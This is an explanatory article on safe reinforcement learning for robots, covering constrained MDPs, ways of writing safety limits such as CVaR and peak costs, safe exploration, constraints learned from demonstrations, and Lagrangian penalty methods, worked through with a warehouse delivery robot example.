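# Building safety constraints into robot learning while keeping robots adaptable

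## What must a robot do to learn and stay safe at once?

Safe robot learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning that studies how robots can improve through practice while staying within limits on harm to people, property and themselves. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which a control program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The program has to try some actions before it can predict their outcomes, but the limits on harm rule some of these out. Engineers therefore have to decide how much practice a robot can do without, and what they can provide beforehand to reduce the amount it needs.

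### Reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. For a robot, the agent is the control program, and the environment is everything the program acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, for instance the positions and speeds of the robot and the people around it. The program picks an action, such as a steering command. The environment then moves to a new state, and the program receives a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. The policy is the rule that turns the robot's observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to collect more reward.

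Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, a number just below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 10 is worth about 6.7 after 40 steps and 5.5 after 60. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average discounted total. To find it, the program must explore, which means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. Without exploration, a delivery robot would keep using the first route that worked.

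As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI*, trials on a real robot use up time, energy, equipment and human supervision, and a failure may leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. Most robots therefore practise first in a simulator. Modern simulators run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, according to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, and engineers can stage dangerous situations as often as they like. They then transfer the learned policy to the real robot.

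Another survey, *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely run on real legged robots with no further training, while policies for handling objects usually need some real data. Transfer is difficult because the simulator differs from the real robot and its surroundings, a difference called the simulation gap. A policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it. They add that simulators usually represent people as simple figures with preset movements. A robot that will work among people therefore gets poor practice with the most important part of its environment.

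### A warehouse robot with a budget

Take a wheeled robot that carries parcels from the shelves to a packing station. It can drive a fast route down an aisle where people work, or a slow route around them. Each delivery earns a reward of 10. A "close pass", in which the robot comes within half a metre of a person, counts as a cost of 1, and no trip has more than one. With illustrative figures, the choice looks like this:

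| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to delivery | 40 | 60 |
| Discounted reward | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Average cost per trip | 0.2 | 0 |

A program that maximises reward alone drives the fast route every time. The usual way to stop it is to keep the cost as a separate score and cap it. This gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In symbols:

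$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at step t, 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes, and d is the budget. The goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. The warehouse example does not discount the cost, so a close pass late in a trip counts as much as an early one.

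Suppose the budget is 0.05, or one close pass in twenty trips on average. The fast route exceeds it. The slow route stays 0.05 below it, a margin called the slack. The best mixture takes the fast route on a random quarter of trips, which uses the whole budget (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05) and raises the average reward from 5.5 to 5.8. This is consistent with Altman's theory, in which the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random. People in the aisle might object that every fast trip still carries a one-in-five chance of a close pass, since the budget limits only the average. Stricter kinds of limit hold at every moment.

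All this arithmetic depends on the figure of 0.2, which a learning robot doesn't have at the start. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies constrained learning to humanoid and flying robots, the rule by which one state leads to the next is also unknown at the start. The warehouse robot can learn how often it meets people in the aisle by driving down it, but the budget restricts that driving.

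### Three kinds of adaptability

The robot's ability to explore and perform well suffers most directly. Suppose the aisle empties after 8 p.m. A robot that must take the slow route until it has evidence that the fast one is safe never collects evidence about the evenings. It loses 1.2 units of reward on every late trip, and its records don't show the loss.

A robot should also adjust when its body or surroundings change. Gao and colleagues note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail under another, and that several changes can happen together, which makes it hard to tell what needs adapting. If the warehouse robot's brakes wear down, it has to brake hard from full speed to measure its new stopping distance, but a speed limit may forbid that test. If someone stacks pallets across the slow route and the rule allows no close passes, the robot has no permitted way through and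 stands still.

Finally, people change what they want from a robot. If the new task is to hand parcels directly to workers, the half-metre rule counts every successful handover as a violation. The limit can also change. If the manager cuts the budget to zero after an accident, a policy that sends a quarter of its trips down the aisle is in breach, and someone has to retrain it. Retraining can cause forgetting, in which the robot loses performance or safety that it had before.

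### Why failure-free learning needs prior knowledge

The standard theory of exploration mostly assumes that any mistake can be undone, so it offers little help in designing an algorithm that explores freely without ever making a serious mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before exploration based on that assumption made any progress. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash.

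Changing the learning algorithm does not remove the obstacle. Suppose two warehouses each have a loading ramp that the robot has never used. In the first, the ramp holds and shortens every later trip. In the second, it collapses and wrecks the robot. Until the robot drives onto the ramp, it receives the same camera images, rewards and costs in both warehouses. A learning algorithm responds only to its data, so the probability that the robot ever tries the ramp is also the same in both. If the robot must never break, that probability has to be zero, because any larger value risks a wreck in the second warehouse. But then the robot never uses the ramp in the first warehouse either, and it forgoes the shorter trips.

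Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, work out how much reward a program can lose because of it. In each of T rounds, their program either abstains, for a guaranteed reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Every situation is far from any familiar one, and the program is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. Committing always earns 1 in the first world and 1 − LT in the second, where L sets how fast outcomes can worsen as situations become less familiar. The program's expected regret (the reward it loses compared with the best choices) is at least (LT − 1)/2 if it ever commits and at least T/2 if it never does. Both bounds grow linearly with T, so the program does not get better on average however long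 it runs. The proof makes the strong assumption that the possible damage grows with the number of rounds, but the T/2 bound for a program that never commits does not depend on it.

The problem remains even if a robot only has to be safe with high probability rather than with certainty. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a result showing that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee this weaker form of safety and also bring its average loss down to zero, even when the task is a simple repeated choice among a few actions.

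Requiring optimal performance leads to the opposite failure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless some course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. The theorem applies to learners that start with no knowledge at all, which engineers seldom build. A warehouse robot, for example, doesn't have to cope with every computable environment.

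A robot that must learn without failing needs information that its own trials did not supply. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that a robot can learn about an action before trying it. Real warehouses rarely look identical, and a weak ramp may have cracks that make this possible. But a robot can treat cracks as a warning only if it already links them to collapse, from earlier data or from its designers.

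That information can be a model, such as equations that give the stopping distance from speed, weight and friction. If the equations are right, the robot can use them to rule out an action by calculation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes methods with formal guarantees as hard to apply to robots, because they need highly accurate models and real machines have dynamics that the models leave out. A simulator is a model that the robot can practise in, where it can crash many times without damaging the real machine. But if the simulated ramp is stronger than the real one, what the robot learns there will be wrong for the real ramp.

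A known safe region gives the robot somewhere to start from and return to. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover started on flat ground near a crater that would trap it if it entered. It expanded its safe area as it gathered terrain data, and explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. It avoided some safe ground near the crater because it had too little data. When the rover didn't check whether it could return, it soon reached a spot with no safe path onward and could explore no further. A safety rule can therefore also increase how much a robot learns.

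A backup controller is a policy that the designers already trust, such as taking the slow route or stopping. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that runs the trusted policy until it has enough data. The algorithm then overestimates every uncertain reward, which draws it towards unfamiliar actions, and every uncertain cost, which keeps it within the budget. The paper proves that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, no policy the algorithm runs exceeds the budget, and its average loss of reward still shrinks towards zero.

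The warehouse robot shows how this gets around the two-worlds argument. The slow route has a cost of 0 and no trip can have a cost above 1, so the robot can take the fast route on one trip in twenty while knowing nothing about it. Even in the worst case, its average cost stays within the budget of 0.05. As the data begin to show that the fast route's true cost is 0.2, the robot can raise the share to one trip in four. Slack in the budget allows this exploration, and in the bound that Liu and colleagues prove, halving the slack at least doubles the possible loss of reward. But the budget limits only the average cost, so a robot could stay within it and still be wrecked on the ramp.

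Demonstrations show the robot how a person, or another program, does the task. They save much trial and error, but the demonstrator may have broken the constraints the robot must obey. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) therefore move the policy towards the demonstrated behaviour in each round of training, then bring it back within the constraints. On five control tasks, they report a tenth as many violations as earlier methods and 40% more reward on average.

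A person can also demonstrate on request, when the robot meets something unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) found in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the helper's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the requests and the added risk can both shrink towards zero.

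### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints "during training and deployment". Many methods meet them only in deployment. For example, the algorithm in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches zero violations once training has converged, but it can break the limits before then. Those violations do no harm in a simulator, but a robot training on a warehouse floor could wreck itself before it learns a safe policy.

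A robot's average safety violation can fall while its total violation keeps growing. Liu and colleagues compare their method with earlier algorithms whose total violation grows with the square root of the number of training episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, the violation per episode falls to a hundredth of its starting level, but the total rises to a hundred times what it was after one episode. Where no trusted policy is available, Liu and colleagues' second algorithm at least keeps the total below a fixed limit, however long training lasts.

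Most robots today can do the riskiest part of their learning in simulation, and the main concern for them is safety after training. A robot that keeps learning at work tries out actions around the people its safety limit protects, so the limit has to hold while the policy is still changing.

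## How is a safety requirement written so that a learner can use it?

A training algorithm can apply a limit only if engineers define it in numbers that the algorithm can compute. They first choose a cost, such as 1 for each close pass by the warehouse robot, and then choose which quantity calculated from those costs to limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. The table below covers the main options, including one that limits costs in the worst runs and one that limits the largest single cost. In the formulas, cₜ is the cost at step t, C is the total cost of a run, and d is the budget.

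| What the engineers limit | Formula | What the robot may still do | Hazards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | Have a terrible run, if other runs make up for it | Wear, energy use, light scuffs |
| Probability of an unsafe run | $\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \delta$ | Fail in a share δ of runs, however badly | Falls, crashes |
| Average over the worst runs | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le d$ | Exceed the budget in some runs, if the worst share α averages within it | Collisions in cluttered or crowded places |
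| Average peak cost | $\mathbb{E}[\max_t c_t] \le b$ | Stay near the limit b for any length of time, and exceed it in unlucky runs | Torque spikes, impact forces |
| Cost at every step | $c_t \le b$ for all t, with probability 1 | Nothing that costs more than b | Distance from people, altitude limits |

Only the limit at every step is a hard limit. The others are soft, because they hold on average or with a stated probability.

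### How an average hides disasters

Most research limits the average total cost. This cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so algorithms built to estimate rewards can estimate it too. A limit on the total also suits harms that add up, such as gearbox wear, where many small amounts are about as bad as one large one.

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps protects poorly against rare disasters. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run. A policy that has no unsafe steps in 95% of its runs and 500 in the other 5% averages 0.05 × 500 = 25, so it meets the limit even though one run in twenty goes badly wrong.

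*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested for this pattern in policies from five standard algorithms. The study used three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget when averaged over all episodes, so their problem was not limited to the worst runs. The exception was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep the average within its budget. On one task it averaged 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, so it still had dangerous runs even though it did little of the task.

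### Limits on failures and on the worst runs

If one failure is enough to wreck the robot, engineers can limit the probability that a run contains any failure. Kushwaha and colleagues give falls by legged robots as an example. Such a limit means little unless the length of the run is also given. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres and colleagues allow a small drone a 5% probability of breaching the safety requirement in a ten-second run, by coming within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. If breaches in successive runs are independent, six runs at the permitted rate, or a minute of flight, have a 26% chance of at least one breach.

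Where some cost is acceptable, engineers can instead limit the probability that the total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ, so that Pr(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calls this a value-at-risk constraint and suggests it for preventing damage to a robot's components. But the constraint does not limit how far a bad run can exceed the threshold. If engineers allow 5% of runs to exceed the budget of 25, the policy described earlier passes whether its bad runs cost 500 or 5,000.

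Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does depend on the size of the excess. It is the average cost of the worst share α of runs, and algorithms often compute it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\eta)\big]\Big)$$

Here η is a trial threshold, and the second term measures how far runs go above it. The best η is the cost that only the worst share α of runs exceed. In the example, with α = 0.1, half of the worst tenth of runs cost 500 and half cost nothing. The CVaR is therefore 250, ten times the budget, and it would be 2,500 if the bad runs cost 5,000. (Some papers, including *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), use α for the remaining share of runs, so their α = 0.9 means the same worst tenth.)

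If a policy's CVaR is within the budget, the policy exceeds the budget in at most a fraction α of runs. Engineers can therefore use CVaR to enforce a probability limit, although doing so rules out some policies that meet the limit. CVaR is also hard to estimate when α is small. With 100 runs and α = 0.01, the whole estimate comes from a single run.

Tangri and Calliess avoid this by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the runs. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that at most a share ε of runs exceed ℓ if

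$$\mu \le \ell \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (\ell-\mu)^2$$

For ε = 1%, the mean has to be about ten standard deviations below the limit. If the costs followed a bell curve, 2.3 would be enough. The estimate is steadier, but the robot has to reject many policies that are safe enough.

A stricter limit also does not guarantee that training will find a useful policy that meets it. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on navigation among many hazards, the reward fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had a safety cost above about 130. On two simulated robots that had to run or hop below a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within the cost limit and kept a high reward. A policy could reliably produce safe, rewarding runs in those tasks, but safe runs in the navigation tasks earned little reward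 or happened too rarely.

### Peak costs and limits at every step

A total can also hide a single large violation. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.01 on each of 100 steps, the total cost is 1. If it exceeds the limit by 1 on a single step, the total is also 1, but that step may strip a gear. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the largest cost in a run. On a simulated running robot, the cost at each step is the amount by which the strongest joint command exceeds 0.5. A peak limit doesn't depend on how long the strain lasts, so a motor that can overheat needs a separate budget for heat.

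If the peak must stay below b in every possible run, the requirement is the same as a hard limit at every step. To make it easier to learn, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace it with an estimate that works backwards from the end of the run. For runs of fixed length, the value of a state s is

$$V(s) = \max\big\{c(s),\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

where s′ is the next state. When nothing is random, this equals the peak cost. Otherwise it can be too low. Suppose the current state costs 0.5 and the next and last state costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The formula gives 0.5, but the average peak is 0.75, and half of all runs reach 1. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also prove that training methods which put a price on cost can miss the best permitted policy under this kind of limit, even in a problem with two states.

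A hard limit suits hazards where even one breach is unacceptable. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples torque limits on robot arms, minimum distances for vehicles and altitude corridors for drones. The threshold can vary, as a speed limit does along a road. A policy can meet a hard limit only if disturbances are bounded. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can keep a drone in its corridor with probability 1. Engineers often enforce hard limits with a safety filter, a component separate from the policy that checks each action.

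A budget that every run must meet is stricter than an average budget but looser than a ban. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn it into a limit at every step. The robot tracks its remaining allowance, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step, and it may never take an action whose cost exceeds what is left. If the warehouse robot may make three close passes per shift, it can choose when to make them, and after the third it has to use the slow route. The policy's observations must include the remaining allowance, because the right action depends on it. Wachi and colleagues note that requirements that must hold with certainty usually lead to lower rewards than requirements on an average.

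### Turning a probability into a budget

Many algorithms accept only limits on average cost, so engineers who want to limit the probability of failure have to translate it. Let Uₜ be 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state at step t and 0 otherwise, in a run of N steps. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Therefore

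$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_{t}\Pr(U_t=1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}U_t\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps per run. If it is at most δ, the probability of an unsafe run is at most δ too. Mestres and colleagues impose this condition by counting 1 for each unsafe step, subtracting δ/N at every step, and requiring the average total to be zero or less.

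A humanoid that chooses 50 actions a second takes 500 steps in a ten-second run. If the permitted probability of failure is 1%, the budget is an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run, or one unsafe step in 50,000. If each failure lasts 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, the average stays within this budget only if at most one run in 2,000 fails, which is 20 times stricter than the one in 100 that the engineers asked for. A humanoid that stumbled for 0.4 seconds in one run out of 200 would meet the original requirement but use ten times the budget, so the training algorithm would make it more cautious than the engineers required.

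Engineers can avoid the excess by counting only the first failure in each run. If a fall ends the run, the count is 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of a fall. Counting once is less convenient for a drone that enters a safety margin and flies on. Ending the run there would keep it from practicing how to get out, so the algorithm would need to record whether the drone has already failed.

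Discounting, by contrast, can weaken the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, a breach on the last of 500 steps counts less than 1% as much as a breach on the first. Mestres and colleagues derive the factor by which this can weaken the guarantee, which is about 30 for 500 steps. A budget meant to limit the chance of failure to 1% therefore guarantees only a limit of about 30%. In their humanoid tasks they permit 10%, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. They report that their robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. Dividing the budget by the same factor would restore the guarantee but make the limit stricter.

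### Why rare failure signals stall learning

A cost of 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one matches a probability limit exactly, but an algorithm learns little from it. If 1% of runs fail, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the algorithm gets no information about how to become safer. If one run does fail, the single 1 at the end does not show which of its 500 actions caused the failure. Mestres and colleagues found that such a constraint "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is sparse.

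They therefore trained their robots with a smoothed cost. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N, as before. In an acceptable state s, the cost is

$$\frac{\delta}{N}\big(e^{-h(s)}-1\big)$$

where h(s) measures the distance from the edge of the acceptable region. At the edge the cost is 0, and far inside it falls to −δ/N. The robot can now improve its score by moving away from danger before anything has gone wrong. For the drone, h uses the clearance predicted over the next half second, so the cost rises as soon as the drone is on course for an obstacle. The graded part is small. In the humanoid tasks it varies by at most 0.0002 per step, against about 1 for a breach, but the robot receives it on every step. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original one, so a policy that meets the smoothed limit also meets the original.

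Simpler methods can also give an early warning. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* starts penalizing the robot at a danger distance and ends the run at a smaller collision distance. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), simulated running robots learn from their actual speed, although the benchmark only records whether they exceed the speed limit. The paper keeps the yes-or-no signal for navigation, where it finds no equally natural quantity to measure.

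A graded cost can rule out more than the engineers intended. Suppose the warehouse robot's cost rises steadily from 0 at a distance of 1.5 metres to 1 at half a metre. Passing someone at 0.8 metres is allowed under the original rule, but it now costs 0.7. Unless the engineers raise the budget, the robot can use it up in a busy aisle without ever coming within half a metre of anyone.

### Limits learned from demonstrations

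Sometimes nobody can write down the safety limit. A forklift driver may know how to pass a colleague safely without being able to state the rule in metres and seconds. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a method for inferring such rules from recordings of people who follow them.

The recordings usually fit several rules. If a driver always takes the slow route, the aisle may be forbidden, or the driver may be keeping two metres away from people or simply like the slow route. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same behaviour. The usual remedy, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes, is to assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the recordings. This gives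 a definite answer but tends to permit too much. The set includes a prohibition only if the driver gave up some reward to respect it, so a dangerous ramp that led nowhere useful would stay permitted.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one state and two actions. The expert prefers some variety and may choose the second action at most three quarters of the time. The first action earns 0 and the second earns 2, so the expert chooses the second as often as the limit allows. The expert would behave the same way if the second action earned any reward above about 1.1, so a learner can't work out from the behaviour how much the expert values that action. Imperfect demonstrations make inference harder still. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which recovers a budget on total cost,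 warns that its method would probably infer false constraints that make a clumsy demonstration look optimal.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that uses demonstrations in place of a stated safety rule. It trains a classifier to estimate how likely it is that a state comes from the demonstrations. The robot receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also pushes the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state down to that of a similar demonstrated one, so that a high but untested estimate does not lead the robot away from the demonstrated behavior.

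SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task from a person at a keyboard. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode for an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety, for SafeQIL and for the person.

| Task | No safety limit (reward / cost) | SafeQIL (reward / cost) | Person (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
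| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost in every task, but the cost stayed well above the person's, which was zero. In three tasks, SafeQIL also earned less reward than the person. Two methods that infer the constraints explicitly had mixed results. In most of their trials on the first task, their safety cost was higher than that of the algorithm that ignored safety.

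More demonstrations made most of the methods worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros collected the extra recordings over several days, and they suspect the demonstrator's habits changed during that time, leading to conflicting actions in similar situations. With eight times the data on the first task, SafeQIL's cost varied so much between training runs that a pessimistic estimate put it slightly above the cost of the algorithm with no safety limit.

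A limit based on familiarity also restricts adaptation. If pallets block the warehouse robot's usual route, the robot treats a safe detour that nobody demonstrated as no safer than a dangerous one. Engineers can relax an explicit half-metre rule, and some methods let them change the limit after training, but a robot that learned its limit from recordings needs new recordings that show the detour.

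## How do penalties and Lagrange multipliers balance reward against safety?

Once engineers have chosen a cost and a budget, the training algorithm still has to weigh cost against reward. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, so that the robot learns from the score r − wc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and w is a fixed weight. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise that score. The widely used Lagrangian method instead adjusts the weight during training.

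### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

In a simpler version of the warehouse example, the fast route earns a reward of 10 and always involves one close pass, while the slow route earns 6 and involves none. The budget is an average of 0.3 close passes per trip, so the best policy takes the fast route on a random 30% of trips and earns an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. The table shows how three policies score under different penalty weights.

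| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score, w = 3 | Score, w = 4 | Score, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Fast on 30% of trips | 7.2 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot always takes the fast route if the weight is below 4, which incurs more than three times the permitted cost, and always takes the slow route if the weight is above 4, which gives up 1.2 units of reward that the budget would have allowed. At exactly 4, all three policies score the same, so no weight makes the best policy score higher than both of the others.

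Most real tasks offer many behaviours between the extremes, so the cost changes less abruptly with the weight. The right weight is still hard to predict. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that finding it can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because no simple rule links the weight to the cost of the resulting policy. The right weight also depends on the units. If engineers multiply every reward by 10, they have to multiply the weight by 10 too.

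Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of penalty weight matters. They trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, repeating each combination ten times. The right weight varied with the task and the cost limit. For a robot circling inside boundaries, pushing the cost below about 20 greatly reduced reward, while allowing a higher cost added little. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, reward fell steeply when the cost limit dropped below about 25, rose steeply when it passed 300, and changed less in between.

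Even a weight chosen from this sweep could miss its target. On the circling task, the weight selected for a cost limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75, which left most of the allowed cost unused. The whole study took about 57,000 processor-core hours, and engineers with a new robot would need to run their own sweep.

### The Lagrangian method, step by step

The Lagrangian method turns the weight into a variable, the Lagrange multiplier λ. It combines reward and cost in one expression:

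$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here J_r and J_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and d is the budget. The multiplier is a price per unit of cost. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the price that makes this maximum as small as possible. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records the rewards and costs.
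2. The program estimates the average total cost per episode and subtracts the budget.
3. It changes the price in proportion to the difference: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where η is a learning rate.
4. It improves the policy using r − λc as the reward.

Many programs update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change small. PPO uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. The program estimates one advantage for reward, A_r, and another for cost, A_c, then combines them as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the two estimates separate because λ can change quickly, and an estimate of the combined score would then be out of date. Dividing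 by 1 + λ stops a large λ from making the update too large.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a library of safe learning algorithms, gives example code with a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. With those settings, the formula in step 3 raises the multiplier to 0.876 after one batch with an average cost of 50. The engineers no longer choose the final weight, but they still choose its starting value and how fast it changes. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a similar library, warns that high values for these settings can lead to low reward, and low values to violations.

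Proofs that the method converges usually assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the robot may then exceed its limit for many updates before the multiplier is large enough to stop it.

### The right price can leave the policy undecided

Suppose the warehouse program starts with λ = 0, uses a learning rate of 0.5 and finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. On the fast route, the cost exceeds the budget by 0.7, so each update raises λ by 0.35. The robot takes the fast route on every trip for twelve batches, until λ reaches 4.2. It then switches to the slow route, where the cost is 0.3 under budget, so each update lowers λ by 0.15, to 4.05 and then 3.9. At 3.9, the robot switches back to the fast route.

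The robot keeps switching routes for as long as training continues. A fast batch raises λ by 0.35 and a slow one lowers it by 0.15, so over the long run the robot takes the fast route in 30% of batches, which is the right share. But if the engineers stop training and install the latest policy, the robot will always take one route. Setting λ to exactly 4 doesn't help either, because every mixture of the routes then has the same value of L, including those that exceed the budget.

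*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a patrol robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place between them. When the multipliers for both regions are 1, every policy scores the same. With other multipliers, the highest-scoring policy neglects at least one of the regions. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each place, but no pair of multipliers makes it score higher than every other policy.

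This problem is likely to be common. The best policy in a CMDP often has to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that doesn't. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that when randomness is required, several policies must tie for the highest penalized reward at the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

### Why prices can still reach the best reward

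Averaged over its switching, the warehouse robot earns 7.2, the most that the budget allows. Paternain and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the method can work despite the ties. For each price λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. In the warehouse,

$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 10 - 0.7\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 4 \\ 6 + 0.3\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 4 \end{cases}$$

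No policy within the budget can earn more reward than D(λ), because the term −λ(J_c − d) is never negative for such a policy. Every value of λ therefore gives an upper bound on the permitted reward. The lowest bound, at λ = 4, is 7.2, which is also the reward of the best permitted policy. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best permitted reward, is therefore zero here.

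The theorem guarantees a zero gap for any CMDP in which rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. The second requirement is called Slater's condition.

Theorems like this usually apply to convex problems, in which a weighted average of two solutions does at least as well as the same weighted average of their results. In constrained reinforcement learning, averaging two policies' action probabilities does not guarantee this. Suppose one policy turns left at two junctions in a row and another turns right at both. Their equal average turns either way with equal probability at each junction, so it goes left and then right on a quarter of its trips. Neither original policy takes that route, and it might lead to a dead end.

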